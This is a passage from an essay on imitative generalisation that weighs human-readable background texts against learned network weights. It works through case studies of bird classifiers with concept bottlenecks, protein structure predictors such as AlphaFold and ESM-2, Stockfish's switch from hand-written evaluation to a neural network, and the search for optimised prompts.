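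Restricting each score to a small patch of the image reduced the leakage. Accuracy based on the scores fell from 72 per cent with the whole image to 43 per cent with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Some of this drop came from losing useful visual information, since a small patch may not show the shape of a wing. Even with small patches, the model often used the bird's head as evidence about its body, wings and tail, because the head is a good guide to the species.

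Verbal descriptions could work better than the 37.5 per cent figure suggests. Eight perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 species, so 112 concepts are more than enough in principle. But a single crowd worker marked each photograph, many features were out of sight, and a tick for "curved beak" does not record how curved the beak is. A more careful writer could include such details. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some of the extra accuracy may come from real visual evidence that the marks missed. The accuracy lost by naming features on this task could therefore be anywhere from a few percentage points to several tens of points.

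One of their results supports a design choice in imitative generalisation. When they rewarded the patch-based model for predicting the right species as well as the right concepts, the concept scores carried more information about the species, and species accuracy rose from 43 to 55 per cent. But concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 per cent. Changing what the words meant could increase this reward. Christiano's scheme removes that incentive by training the model of the reader only to imitate human answers.

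### When random words work as well

A model can also score well with words unrelated to the images it classifies. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts for ImageNet100 with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The most common recent design stayed above 85 per cent accuracy with either list.

Simple algebra explains this result. In that design, each concept score is a weighted sum of the image network's outputs, and each label score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Suppose the network has two outputs, a and b, and the meaningless concepts "zorb" and "quix" have the scores 2a + b and a − b. Then a = (zorb + quix)/3 and b = (zorb − 2 × quix)/3, so the classifier can recover both outputs exactly. With enough concepts, the bottleneck removes no information from the network's outputs, whatever the concepts are called.

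Tapli and colleagues fixed this by adding a step that is not a weighted sum, and the results in the first table come from the corrected design. With meaningless concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. Since the model kept most of its accuracy with concepts that meant nothing to a person, the gap of 0.4 points cannot be taken as the full loss from relying on words. Tapli and colleagues say that their models need further checks for leakage.

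Another test measured how sharply an image picks out a few concepts from a list. Lower scores are sharper, and a list of 100 equally matched concepts would score 4.61. For scenes, the relevant concepts scored 3.08 and the Roman law terms 4.51. For birds, the attributes that people had marked scored 4.31 and the Roman law terms 4.49. The vision-language model behind these scores apparently linked attributes such as "curved beak" to the bird images little better than it linked legal terms, so it may be a poor stand-in for a human reader on fine details.

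*Waffling around for Performance* (2023), by Roth and colleagues, reports a similar result for a simpler method, in which a vision-language model compares each photograph with a short text about each class. Earlier work had added GPT-written descriptions to the class names, for example that a certain bird has a long beak. Roth and colleagues added random words and characters instead and matched the accuracy of the real descriptions. The class name was still in the text, and the model had already learned in training what it refers to, so the description added little. But adding a meaningful term, the broad category of the classes, improved accuracy further, especially where class names were vague or ambiguous.

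In imitative generalisation, by contrast, the text would have to supply the knowledge. A reader who doesn't know a breed's name learns nothing from it, so results that depend on familiar names are weak evidence of how well a description could teach an unfamiliar breed.

### Replacing the scores with captions

Cagliyan and colleagues removed the numbers altogether. A vision-language model with about 2 billion weights wrote five captions for each photograph, and a program deleted the names of classes and broader groups. A separate language model then learned to predict the label from the captions alone. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, they used a larger captioning model and three captions per photograph.

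Using captions, the system scored slightly higher on food (93.7 against 92.6 per cent) than the best concept models in the same comparison, which use image networks directly. It scored lower on flowers (84.2 against 99.2), birds (76.9 against 86.7) and ImageNet (73.9 against 83.7). Cagliyan and colleagues did not include an unrestricted classifier, and the systems they compare use different image networks. Some of the shortfall may come from a small captioning model that missed details a better one would have mentioned.

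Adding one typical phrase for the correct class to each caption raised accuracy on the 20 most confusing bird species from 41.7 to 55.5 per cent. This was a generous hint, since choosing the phrase required knowing the answer, but it shows that the content of a caption affects the classifier's predictions.

Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage because the classifier never receives the image. This rules out hidden decimals, but perhaps not the other route that Saralajew and colleagues found. A captioning model that recognises a species might describe its typical features whether or not they are visible, and deleting the species' name would not prevent this. The link between phrases and labels also remains in the language model's weights. The captions describe what is in each photograph, but a background text would also have to state which features belong to which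 species.

### Adding pictures to the text

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a background text can include pictures as well as words. Barnes suggests giving labellers a diagram of each breed's key characteristics. The chick-sexing sheet also had two drawings for each sex alongside the instructions, and Biederman and Shiffrar did not test the words alone. They also proposed an album of rare types with the important features marked, which might replace some of the years sexers spend waiting to see those types.

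Barnes gives an example from OpenAI, where a team built Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to. She says the team learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it, but she gives no measurements.

A simple diagram has most of the advantages of text. A person can look at a drawing of a pointed ear and judge whether it is a plausible mark of a breed, much as they would judge a sentence. Photographs have fewer of these advantages. Someone who learns to recognise huskies from 50 photographs still uses human judgement to generalise to new cases, but what they have learned is tacit. Other people can check the photographs but cannot read the rule that the learner took from them.

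Pictures also leave much more room for information that nobody notices. Barnes's ten-word description of a husky holds about 60 bits, while an uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits. A search that picked photographs for how much they improved predictions might choose ones with tiny details that influence the model of the reader but mean nothing to a person. People judging whether the photographs are plausible would have trouble detecting this form of leakage.

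Allowing pictures means accepting that words alone may not convey perceptual knowledge efficiently. This weakens the requirement for human-readable text only slightly when a labelled drawing is enough, but more when the reader has to learn from many examples. Pictures also help only where people can make sense of what they see, so they may do little for protein folding.

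## Protein structure, where the laws are short and prediction is hard

Proteins are a harder test than birds or dogs, because people aren't practiced at judging them by sight. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 main kinds, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can easily get the sequence of amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape can be slow and expensive. A structure predictor estimates the shape from the sequence.

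Barnes called it "horribly inefficient" to hold AlphaFold's knowledge as text, referring both to the text's length and to the search for the right text. People would have to help optimise a text they could not follow. She told Filan that finding a better format came close to the hard problems of interpretability, the study of what networks have learned.

In principle, a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its shape, and people wrote those laws down long ago. *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* distinguishes protein folding, the series of movements that takes a chain to its final shape, from structure prediction, which only has to find the final shape and can do so by any route. A neural network can predict the shape without simulating the movements that physics describes.

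### Predicting from physics

A chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. To find that shape, physicists use a force field, a formula for the energy of any arrangement of atoms. A typical one is

E = Σ k₁(b − b₀)² + Σ k₂(θ − θ₀)² + Σ k₃[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + Cq₁q₂/r).

The first three sums cover the lengths of bonds (b), the angles between them (θ) and the twists around them (φ). The last sum covers pairs of unbonded atoms, which attract or repel each other depending on their distance r and charges q. The other letters are constants that the force field lists for each type of atom. The formula takes up a few lines and the tables of constants take up some more pages, and a chemist can explain every term.

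To make a prediction, a computer works out the force on each atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step usually covers about 2 femtoseconds, or 2 millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes 500 billion steps.

Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, simulated 12 small proteins, 10 to 80 amino acids long, with a single force field. They used Anton, a supercomputer that Shaw, Dror and colleagues designed for such simulations. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond, for a total of about 8 milliseconds, or 4 trillion steps of 2 femtoseconds each. Eleven of the 12 proteins folded by themselves into their known shapes. The other was unstable in its known shape, so they replaced it with a relative that did fold. For 8 of the final 12, the typical folded shape was within 2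 ångströms of the measured one, averaged over the chain. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom.

So a short written text alone can be enough to predict structure well. But these proteins were chosen because they fold fast, and many others are several times longer and fold much more slowly.

The text is also harder to judge than its length suggests. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* notes that the folded shape of many proteins has only slightly lower free energy than the unfolded chain, so a small error in the force field can make a simulation favour the wrong shape. Suppose the folded shape is lower by 5 units, where one unit is the thermal energy kT. The protein then spends e⁵, or about 148, times as long folded as unfolded, which means it is folded 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose an inaccurate constant favours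 the unfolded chain by 0.1 units for each of 80 amino acids. The folded shape ends up 3 units higher, and the simulated protein is folded only 5 per cent of the time. A chemist could find the whole formula plausible and have no opinion about that constant, which only data can settle. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues had adjusted their own force field to work better across different classes of protein.

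The simulations also yielded some principles that fit in a few sentences. The chain finds its overall layout early, most contacts between distant parts form late, and folding usually follows one main route. A biologist can understand these principles and check them against experiments, but cannot use them to predict the shape of a new protein.

### Rules that experts wrote

In the 1970s, Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman counted how often each amino acid occurs in the two most common local shapes, helices and strands. They turned the counts into rules that people could apply by hand. For example, if four out of six neighbouring amino acids favoured helices, people would mark a helix there and extend it in both directions until the tendency faded.

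These rules are easy to read but weak, because they use only an amino acid's neighbours along the chain. In a folded protein, amino acids from distant parts of the chain often touch, and these contacts affect both the local and the overall shape. Even a perfect list of helices and strands would not show how they pack together.

Rosetta, a widely used program, samples many shapes in search of one with low energy, using an energy function that experts designed by hand. According to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022), it is hard to write an energy function that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even a perfect one would leave an enormous number of shapes to search. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

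### Networks that learn from related proteins

Comparing evolutionarily related proteins can shorten this search. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that tend to change together across related proteins are therefore likely to be in contact. AlphaFold looks up related sequences in a database and uses this pattern, called coevolution, to help predict the shape.

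In CASP14, the 2020 round of a structure prediction contest, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier systems, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Its predictions were often nearly as accurate as experiments. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and other partners. ESMFold works from a single amino acid sequence and has predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins. It relies on ESM-2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in sequences.

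Hand-written energy functions are still used. *tmol* (2026) presents a version of Rosetta's function that runs on graphics processors, for use in machine learning. But the most accurate predictors now rely on knowledge in network weights, and researchers have tried to identify that knowledge.

### An energy function inside AlphaFold

Roney and Ovchinnikov suspected that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function. To test this, they took 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of candidate shapes for each. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one candidate shape at a time, but no related sequences. They scored each candidate by combining AlphaFold's confidence in its output with how closely that output matched the candidate.

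| Method of scoring candidates | Where the knowledge is held | Rank correlation with true quality | Average quality of top choice (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Network weights | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built for this task | Network weights | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy function | Hand-designed formula | 0.760 | 0.901 |

The hand-designed formula ranks the whole list much worse than AlphaFold does, but its top choice is only 0.032 worse on average. So when good candidates are already available, using the hand-designed formula makes the final prediction only slightly less accurate. AlphaFold kept its advantage on new proteins from CASP14, where it chose candidates better than every scoring method in the contest.

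Finding good candidates is harder. Without related sequences or a candidate shape, AlphaFold's predictions for the 133 proteins had an average quality of only 0.408. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold can recognise a good shape but needs coevolution data to find one. They also linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose shapes and the other to score them, and searched for a proposal that scored well. This improved quality by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, so extra computation can replace some of the missing data. However, the search sometimes got stuck on poor shapes.

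"AlphaFold has learned an energy function" is a short, clear description, but nobody can predict a structure from it because the function itself is still in the weights. Anyone who wants a written energy function has to use a formula like Rosetta's, which has the lower scores in the table.

### Stored pairs of sequence motifs

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, investigated how ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch. They considered whether the model had learned the physics of folding, separate statistics for each protein family, or statistics for pairs of short segments that can recur in many families.

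Researchers hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded shape, then gradually revealed more of the chain. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. The prediction often changed suddenly. In one protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 amino acids revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. This suggests that ESM-2 recognises pairs of segments and looks up how they usually fit together.

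That explanation fits in a sentence, but a text used to make the predictions would also have to include the stored statistics. Zhang and colleagues extracted these for individual proteins by changing each amino acid in turn and recording how ESM-2's predictions changed at every other position. For a chain of 200 amino acids, trying 20 options at each position takes 4,000 inputs and produces a 4,000 × 4,000 table, or 16 million numbers.

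Across 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the contacts calculated from these tables were correct, counting only the strongest predictions between distant parts of the chain. A small predictor trained on top of ESM-2 to find contacts scored 87 per cent. The tables therefore recover most of the network's ability to predict contacts, though a full structure requires more than a list of contacts.

However, someone with a new protein would have to run ESM-2 to get its table. A fairer test of written knowledge is the older statistical method, which builds a similar table from related sequences without a neural network. Its equations are simple enough that physicists, computer scientists and computational biologists independently developed almost identical versions, as Ovchinnikov recalled in Owl Posting's *What could Alphafold 4 look like?*. The method scored 67 per cent, 20 points below the trained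 predictor.

Writing out the tables would not save space either. If all 1,431 proteins had 200 amino acids, their tables would hold 23 billion numbers, over seven times as many as the 3 billion weights in the version of ESM-2 that produced them. A writer could leave out the many entries that are close to zero or duplicate others, but people would still have trouble judging the rest. For example, nobody has an intuition about whether leucine at position 40 makes valine at position 112 slightly more likely.

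Zhang and colleagues also found an error that someone using a readable rule might have caught. Cells sometimes make shortened versions of a protein, with pieces missing from the middle of a structured region. For 18 of these, AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and a third network generally predicted the same shape as in the full protein, with a gap where the missing piece had been. One version of the human muscle protein myoglobin lacks two helices. All three networks kept the rest of its shape almost unchanged, which would expose water-avoiding amino acids that the helices normally cover. Zhang and colleagues consider this shape improbable, and such shortened proteins probably often don't fold at all. Biochemists know that water-avoiding amino acids usually end up inside a protein, so anyone applying that rule would have had a reason to doubt the predictions. The error is also evidence that AlphaFold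 hasn't learned a complete energy function, since the exposed patch should score badly under an accurate one. Perhaps the related sequences, which come from full-length proteins, outweigh that penalty in AlphaFold's prediction.

### Naming the features

Researchers have also tried to label what a protein network represents by using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a small version of ESM-2. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 of the network's original units.

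Known concepts covered fewer than 20 per cent of the features, so Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions of 1,200 features. The model then used each description and database notes on new proteins to predict how strongly the feature would respond to those proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, which means the predictions typically accounted for about half of the variation. The test resembles having a reader make predictions from a background text, but the language model was predicting the network's internal activity, not the shape of a protein.

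*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) reports a more relevant test. ESMFold predicts a protein's shape by passing ESM-2's internal numbers to a second network, the folding trunk. Parsan and colleagues replaced those numbers with a reconstruction from sparse features and measured the error on 17 proteins from CASP14.

| What the folding trunk receives | Average error in ångströms |
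|---|---|
| ESM-2's numbers from all layers | 3.1 |
| ESM-2's numbers from one layer | 2.9 |
| That layer, rebuilt from sparse features | 3.2 |
| Nothing from ESM-2 | 15.1 |

Passing everything through the features therefore barely reduced average accuracy. But the sample was small, and Parsan and colleagues left out proteins that ESMFold predicted poorly. Using the features also changed individual predictions. The shapes predicted with and without them differed by 3.1 ångströms on average, as much as either differed from the experimentally measured shapes.

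More importantly, the trunk received the features' exact strengths, not their names. The strengths could carry information that the names do not, as with the bird classifiers. With 32 active features per amino acid, a protein of 200 amino acids would need a list of 6,400 features and their strengths, and the trunk would still have to use knowledge in its own weights to turn that list into a shape.

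Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, found that the trunk works out much of the protein's geometry. They measured how well a simple classifier could tell pairs of amino acids that touch from pairs that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 with ESM-2's numbers and 0.95 with the trunk's features added. For properties of single amino acids, such as whether they lie in the protein's core, the trunk added almost nothing. So Parsan and colleagues made the trunk's input sparse but left most of the knowledge about three-dimensional arrangement untouched.

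A language model named 8,567 features in five of the trunk's 48 blocks. At ten words each, the names would make a book of about 86,000 words, which a person could read in six hours. Liu and colleagues also traced how features influence one another, and about 73 per cent of the links fit known biochemistry. One that did not fit led from a feature for a contact found in helices to a feature for the amino acid valine, which tends to disrupt helices. A person checking whether the links were plausible would reject that one. Doing so might remove an error, or it might remove useful knowledge because the language model had named one of the features badly.

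The features also explained about 60 per cent of the variation in ESMFold's accuracy from one amino acid to the next, which would help someone decide which parts of a prediction to trust. But this result uses feature strengths to predict the network's errors, and does not show that a reader with the book of names could work out a protein's shape. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) also uses features, taken from a protein language model with 6 billion weights, but to predict what enzymes do.

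### Paying for a short text with computation

None of these descriptions of networks predicts structure alone nearly as well as the network does. The short text that does predict structure is the force field, and its cost is in the computation. Kolmogorov complexity misses this cost because it counts only the length of a program. A version with a time limit includes it:

Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that produces x in at most t steps.

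Lowering t can never make this length smaller, because every program that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. Let x be a list of protein sequences with their shapes. If t allows trillions of steps per protein, a force field may be enough, at least for small proteins. To get answers in seconds, people use trained networks with millions or billions of weights. If ESM-2 stored 2 bits in each of its 3 billion weights, as Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did with biographies, writing down its knowledge would take about a billion words. With even less time per answer, the program would have to be a table listing the shape of every protein.

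These are only the best programs found so far, and nobody has shown that a text can't be both short and fast to use. The coevolution rule, "positions that change together probably touch," is encouraging because anyone can understand it and it saves an enormous amount of searching. However, it works only with a large database of related sequences, and the older statistical method that relies on it finds fewer contacts than a trained network.

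Imitative generalisation could make some use of a text that is slow to apply. The reader could be a person who runs simulations on a computer. Every step of a simulation would follow from a formula that people had judged, so it would not be a black box like "believe this network". The reader would need to simulate only a sample of new proteins, and a network would imitate the results for the rest, along with any errors in the force field.

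Choosing the text would still take a lot of computation, because the scheme has to score each candidate against the data. Testing a single change to one constant on 1,000 proteins, with a millisecond of simulation for each, would take one second of simulated time, 125 times as much as Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues collected on Anton.

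## Hand-written and learned judgement in chess and Go

Testing one change to a force field takes an enormous amount of simulation, but a chess program can test a change to its knowledge in games that last about half a minute each. Chess also has a single number for playing strength, the Elo rating. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated d points above an opponent should average

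E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game.

Two players with equal Elo ratings each score an average of 0.5 per game, and a player with a 250-point lead averages 0.81. Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, has run on both hand-written and learned knowledge, so its developers could swap one for the other and count the wins.

### A score that people could read

Stockfish picks a move by searching through possible moves and replies. It scores the positions they lead to, then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta lets it skip moves that cannot affect the choice. Most of the program's judgement about chess is in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position.

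The simplest evaluation function counts pieces. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) gives the textbook values: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. In 1950, Claude Shannon suggested also considering pawn formation and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). He warned that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples" (quoted in Cafiero, 2026).

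Stockfish's hand-written function had 13 named terms, including material, mobility, threats and king safety. Most terms produced two numbers, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blended the totals according to how many pieces were left.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The material is equal and the pawns mirror each other, but White's rook is on a file with no pawns, while Black's is blocked behind its own pawn. The main differences, using the numbers in Stockfish's source code from 2022, are as follows.

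| Term | White (middlegame / endgame) | Black (middlegame / endgame) | White's lead (middlegame / endgame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | equal | equal | 0 / 0 |
| Rook on an open file | 49 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 26 |
| Rook mobility (11 squares against 5) | 45 / 160 | 14 / 100 | 31 / 60 |
| King safety (5 attacked squares on Black's king's side) | 0 / 0 | −40 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Total | | | 120 / 86 |

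With only two rooks left, this is an endgame, so White leads by 86 units. A term called "winnable" then reduces leads that are hard to turn into a win. Here it adds 12 for each of the eight pawns and 21 because there are pawns on both sides of the board, then subtracts 63 for the kings' positions and a fixed 110. The total is −56, which leaves White 30 units ahead, about a seventh of a pawn. A few smaller terms would change the result slightly.

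A club player could follow every line of this and agree with the reasons. But no one can tell without data whether an open file is worth 49 units or 40, as with the constants of a force field. The developers got that data from Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays thousands of test games.

Some terms also interact in ways that are harder to follow. The program added up a dozen measures of danger to the king, added more for any safe checks the opponent could give, then squared the total and divided by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so doubling the danger quadrupled the penalty. Comments in the code give estimates of what each of the dozen measures was worth. The most valuable, at about 24 Elo, was that an opponent without a queen is much less dangerous. Four were worth only about half an Elo point each. If much of the remaining knowledge about chess comes in pieces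 that small, people would have to find and write down a great many of them to make a noticeable difference.

### The network that replaced it

In August 2020, the developers added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, which programmers first used for shogi (Japanese chess). Its inputs are facts such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of piece, there are 40,960 possible facts. Each has its own list of 256 learned numbers.

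To score a position, the program adds together the lists for all the facts that are true to get one list of 256 numbers. It does the same with the facts about the other king. Two small layers of 32 units each turn these 512 numbers into a score. Most moves change only a few facts, so the program can update the previous totals by subtracting the lists for facts that are no longer true and adding the lists for new ones. This makes the network fast enough to score huge numbers of positions during a search on an ordinary processor.

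The original design had about 10.5 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model, but none of the 256 numbers attached to each fact has a name. The network can value a knight on f4 differently for each king square, whereas a hand-written rule would usually give the knight one bonus with a few exceptions.

Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, says that NNUE networks displaced complex evaluation functions without needing human knowledge. This is a fair description of the weights, but people still choose the inputs. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* explains that the networks also learned from the scores of moderate-depth searches. They could therefore learn to predict some of what a search would find. The hand-written terms probably influenced the early networks too, since Stockfish had used those terms in its own searches until then.

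### What the switch gained

| Comparison | Lead in Elo | Stronger side's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written terms, August 2020, one processor thread | 93 | 0.63 |
| The same, with eight threads and twice the time | 89 | 0.63 |
| Stockfish 12 (network) against Stockfish 11 (hand-written) | 130 | 0.68 |
| Later networks against the hand-written terms | about 250 | 0.81 |
| Stockfish in 2023 with the remaining hand-written terms against without | about 2 | 0.50 |

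The first two rows are the fairest test because both sides used the same search and had the same time, so only the evaluation differed. Stockfish's developers played 60,000 games with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, then 40,000 games with more time and processing power. In the first 60,000 games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

The third row includes improvements other than the network, as Stockfish 12's release note credits the network together with "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". In a regression test quoted in the forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, the old and new versions played each opening twice, swapping colours, and the new version won 15 times as many of these pairs as the old one.

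The hand-written terms stayed in the program for three more years. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a patch in August 2020 used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written terms otherwise, which made the program up to 10 per cent faster and gained 20 Elo. The old function was less accurate but quicker, and accuracy matters little when one side is a rook ahead. By 2023 this advantage had nearly gone. Removing the hand-written terms lowered the program's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each and cut about a quarter of its code, according to the developers' message in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers called the old function "probably the best of its class" and deleted it that summer. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, used a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly, as the old function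 had done.

The figure of 2 Elo measures only how much the old terms still added to a program that already had a good network and used those terms in positions where almost any evaluation would be good enough. It can be misread as the value of human chess knowledge.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Both sides used the same search and time limit, so the 2020 result does not reflect a better search algorithm or a faster computer. If anything, equal time favoured the hand-written terms. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* says that the program typically examines about half as many positions per second with the network. The network won despite examining fewer positions, so its advantage in judging each position was probably larger than 93 Elo suggests.

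Effort is harder to compare. People had spent years tuning the hand-written terms, whereas two volunteers supplied the first networks, which beat the old function almost at once. The developers then froze the hand-written function but kept improving the networks. The gap of about 250 Elo is therefore between later networks and rules that nobody was still working on, and more work on the rules might have narrowed it. The developers had also hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code, but by 2023 they had not.

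Human categories later returned as inputs. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, takes in information about threats and pairs of pawns, which a chess player would recognise. But its judgement of how much they matter is still in its weights, which it learned from hundreds of billions of positions. The developers rescored those positions with a network from Leela, another chess program.

The old function was also code, but its rules can be stated exactly in English, as in "add 49 in the middlegame for a rook on a file with no pawns". Ordinary chess advice such as "put your rooks on open files" leaves out the number, and a program given only that advice would have to guess it. So the comparison measures how much capability is lost by using named rules with numerical values. More would presumably be lost with ordinary advice, unless its reader already had a good sense of the numbers.

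Stockfish 11, the readable version without a network, was far better than any person. Its developers estimated that it would be an even match for the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. It still failed Christiano's accuracy condition, because the version with a network beat it.

This strength came from search as well as from the hand-written rules. A mistaken score for one position often does no harm if searching a few moves further exposes the mistake. Search takes little computation in chess because the rules of the game determine exactly what each move does. Go has more moves to consider and no equivalent of counting pieces. Programmers never managed to write a strong evaluation function for it, and programs stayed at the level of serious amateurs until they began using neural networks in the mid-2010s. A field without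 a quick, exact way to look ahead may be more like Go than chess.

### Judgement without search

For the 2024 paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in their positions, which gave about 15 billion scored moves. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without searching through possible replies.

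The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, although Lichess ratings differ from official ones. It still played worse than Stockfish, so the weights held much, but not all, of what the search had found.

Assuming Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight, and 6 bits per word, writing down the network's knowledge would need up to 90 million words, which would take 250 days to read non-stop. Tables that give perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces are far larger, at about 17 terabytes, and according to Stockfish's documentation such tables add only a little strength in ordinary play. The network is much smaller because it generalises from one position to another.

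### Teaching machine knowledge to people

Some of the knowledge in game networks does reach human players. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was rare in human play and a weaker network could learn it from example positions.

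Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the patterns, studied more examples along with AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, practice could account for part of the gain, but the result is encouraging because the grandmasters had already learned most of what chess books can teach.

The grandmasters learned from positions and moves rather than written explanations, so what they learned may be as tacit as the ability to recognize a dog breed after seeing photographs of it.

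In the 2023 paper *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat leading players in 2016 and 2017. Players also broke with earlier patterns of play more often, and their new moves tended to be better than those played before AlphaGo.

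Go programs give a probability of winning and a likely sequence of moves, but no reasons. Players have to work out the reasons or do without them. Some of the players' improvement may also come from memorising openings. The study is good evidence that people can absorb machine knowledge given years of practice and a program to consult, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have learned the same things from a book.

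### Evaluation functions written by language models

Experts no longer have to write every rule themselves. In the 2025 paper *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game in English and some sample games. The model wrote a Python program to simulate the game and functions to estimate how good a position is. An ordinary search algorithm then used this code to choose moves.

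The system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten board and card games, four of which were invented for the study. Invented games leave little room for the model to rely on memorised strategies. People can read, run and correct the code.

However, Gemini was choosing its moves directly, and language models of that period often played badly or even illegally. Beating one is much easier than beating a network trained on the game. The improvement also came partly from having a correct simulator to search with, so the results do not show how good the written judgement was on its own. Newer language models would probably write better functions, and an automatic search could test thousands of them against each other, as Fishtest did with human suggestions. In chess, a readable function would have to gain about 250 Elo on the one that experts spent years tuning just to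 match the networks that replaced it.

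## Searching for the text, and how optimised instructions compare with trained weights

A search for a background text could work like Fishtest, testing one suggested change at a time, but each trial would provide very little information. When a network trains by gradient descent, a forward pass gives the error on some examples. A backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation, gives the effect of a tiny change to each weight. For a network with 7 billion weights, that is 7 billion useful numbers for about as much computation as three trials. Testing a new sentence gives only the new score, which doesn't show which other sentences to change.

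A 1,000-word text drawn from a 50,000-word vocabulary also allows about 50 million single-word replacements, and some improvements need several changes at once. Suppose a text asks the reader to score four features of a dog from 1 to 5 and answer "husky" if the total is above 12. Scoring from 1 to 10 would allow finer judgements, but unless the threshold also rose to about 24, the reader would call far too many dogs huskies. A search that keeps only edits that help on their own would never make this improvement.

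Calculus can still help if the reader is a neural network, because words enter the network as lists of numbers. A program can calculate how those numbers should change and look for words whose numbers are close to the result. However, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* points out that one such method, GCG, can produce random-looking strings that steer a language model but mean nothing to a person. The gradient reflects only how well the text works, so a search for legible text needs another way to keep to sentences that people might write.

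### Imitating how people explore

As a remedy, Christiano and Barnes both suggest training a model to imitate how people write and revise hypotheses. The model can represent each text as a short list of numbers, called a latent code. Nearby codes give related texts, so a search can adjust the code gradually and use the model to turn it back into sentences. In the dog example, one small step might change both the scale and the threshold, because people who change one usually change the other.

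The model that imitates the reader would take the code as its input, which would make the prediction errors differentiable with respect to the code. It would need to be accurate only for texts close to the current one, so it might not be much harder to train than a model that predicts without any text.

For the plan to work, learning to imitate people's exploration has to be easy compared with the rest of the training, and searching through codes has to be easier than searching through the weights of a comparable network. In 2020 Christiano thought both were quite plausible, but he had no experiments to support them. A model that imitates people's exploration would also share their blind spots, so a model of how chicken keepers explored might have taken a long time to suggest looking at the bead.

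### Gradient descent and science

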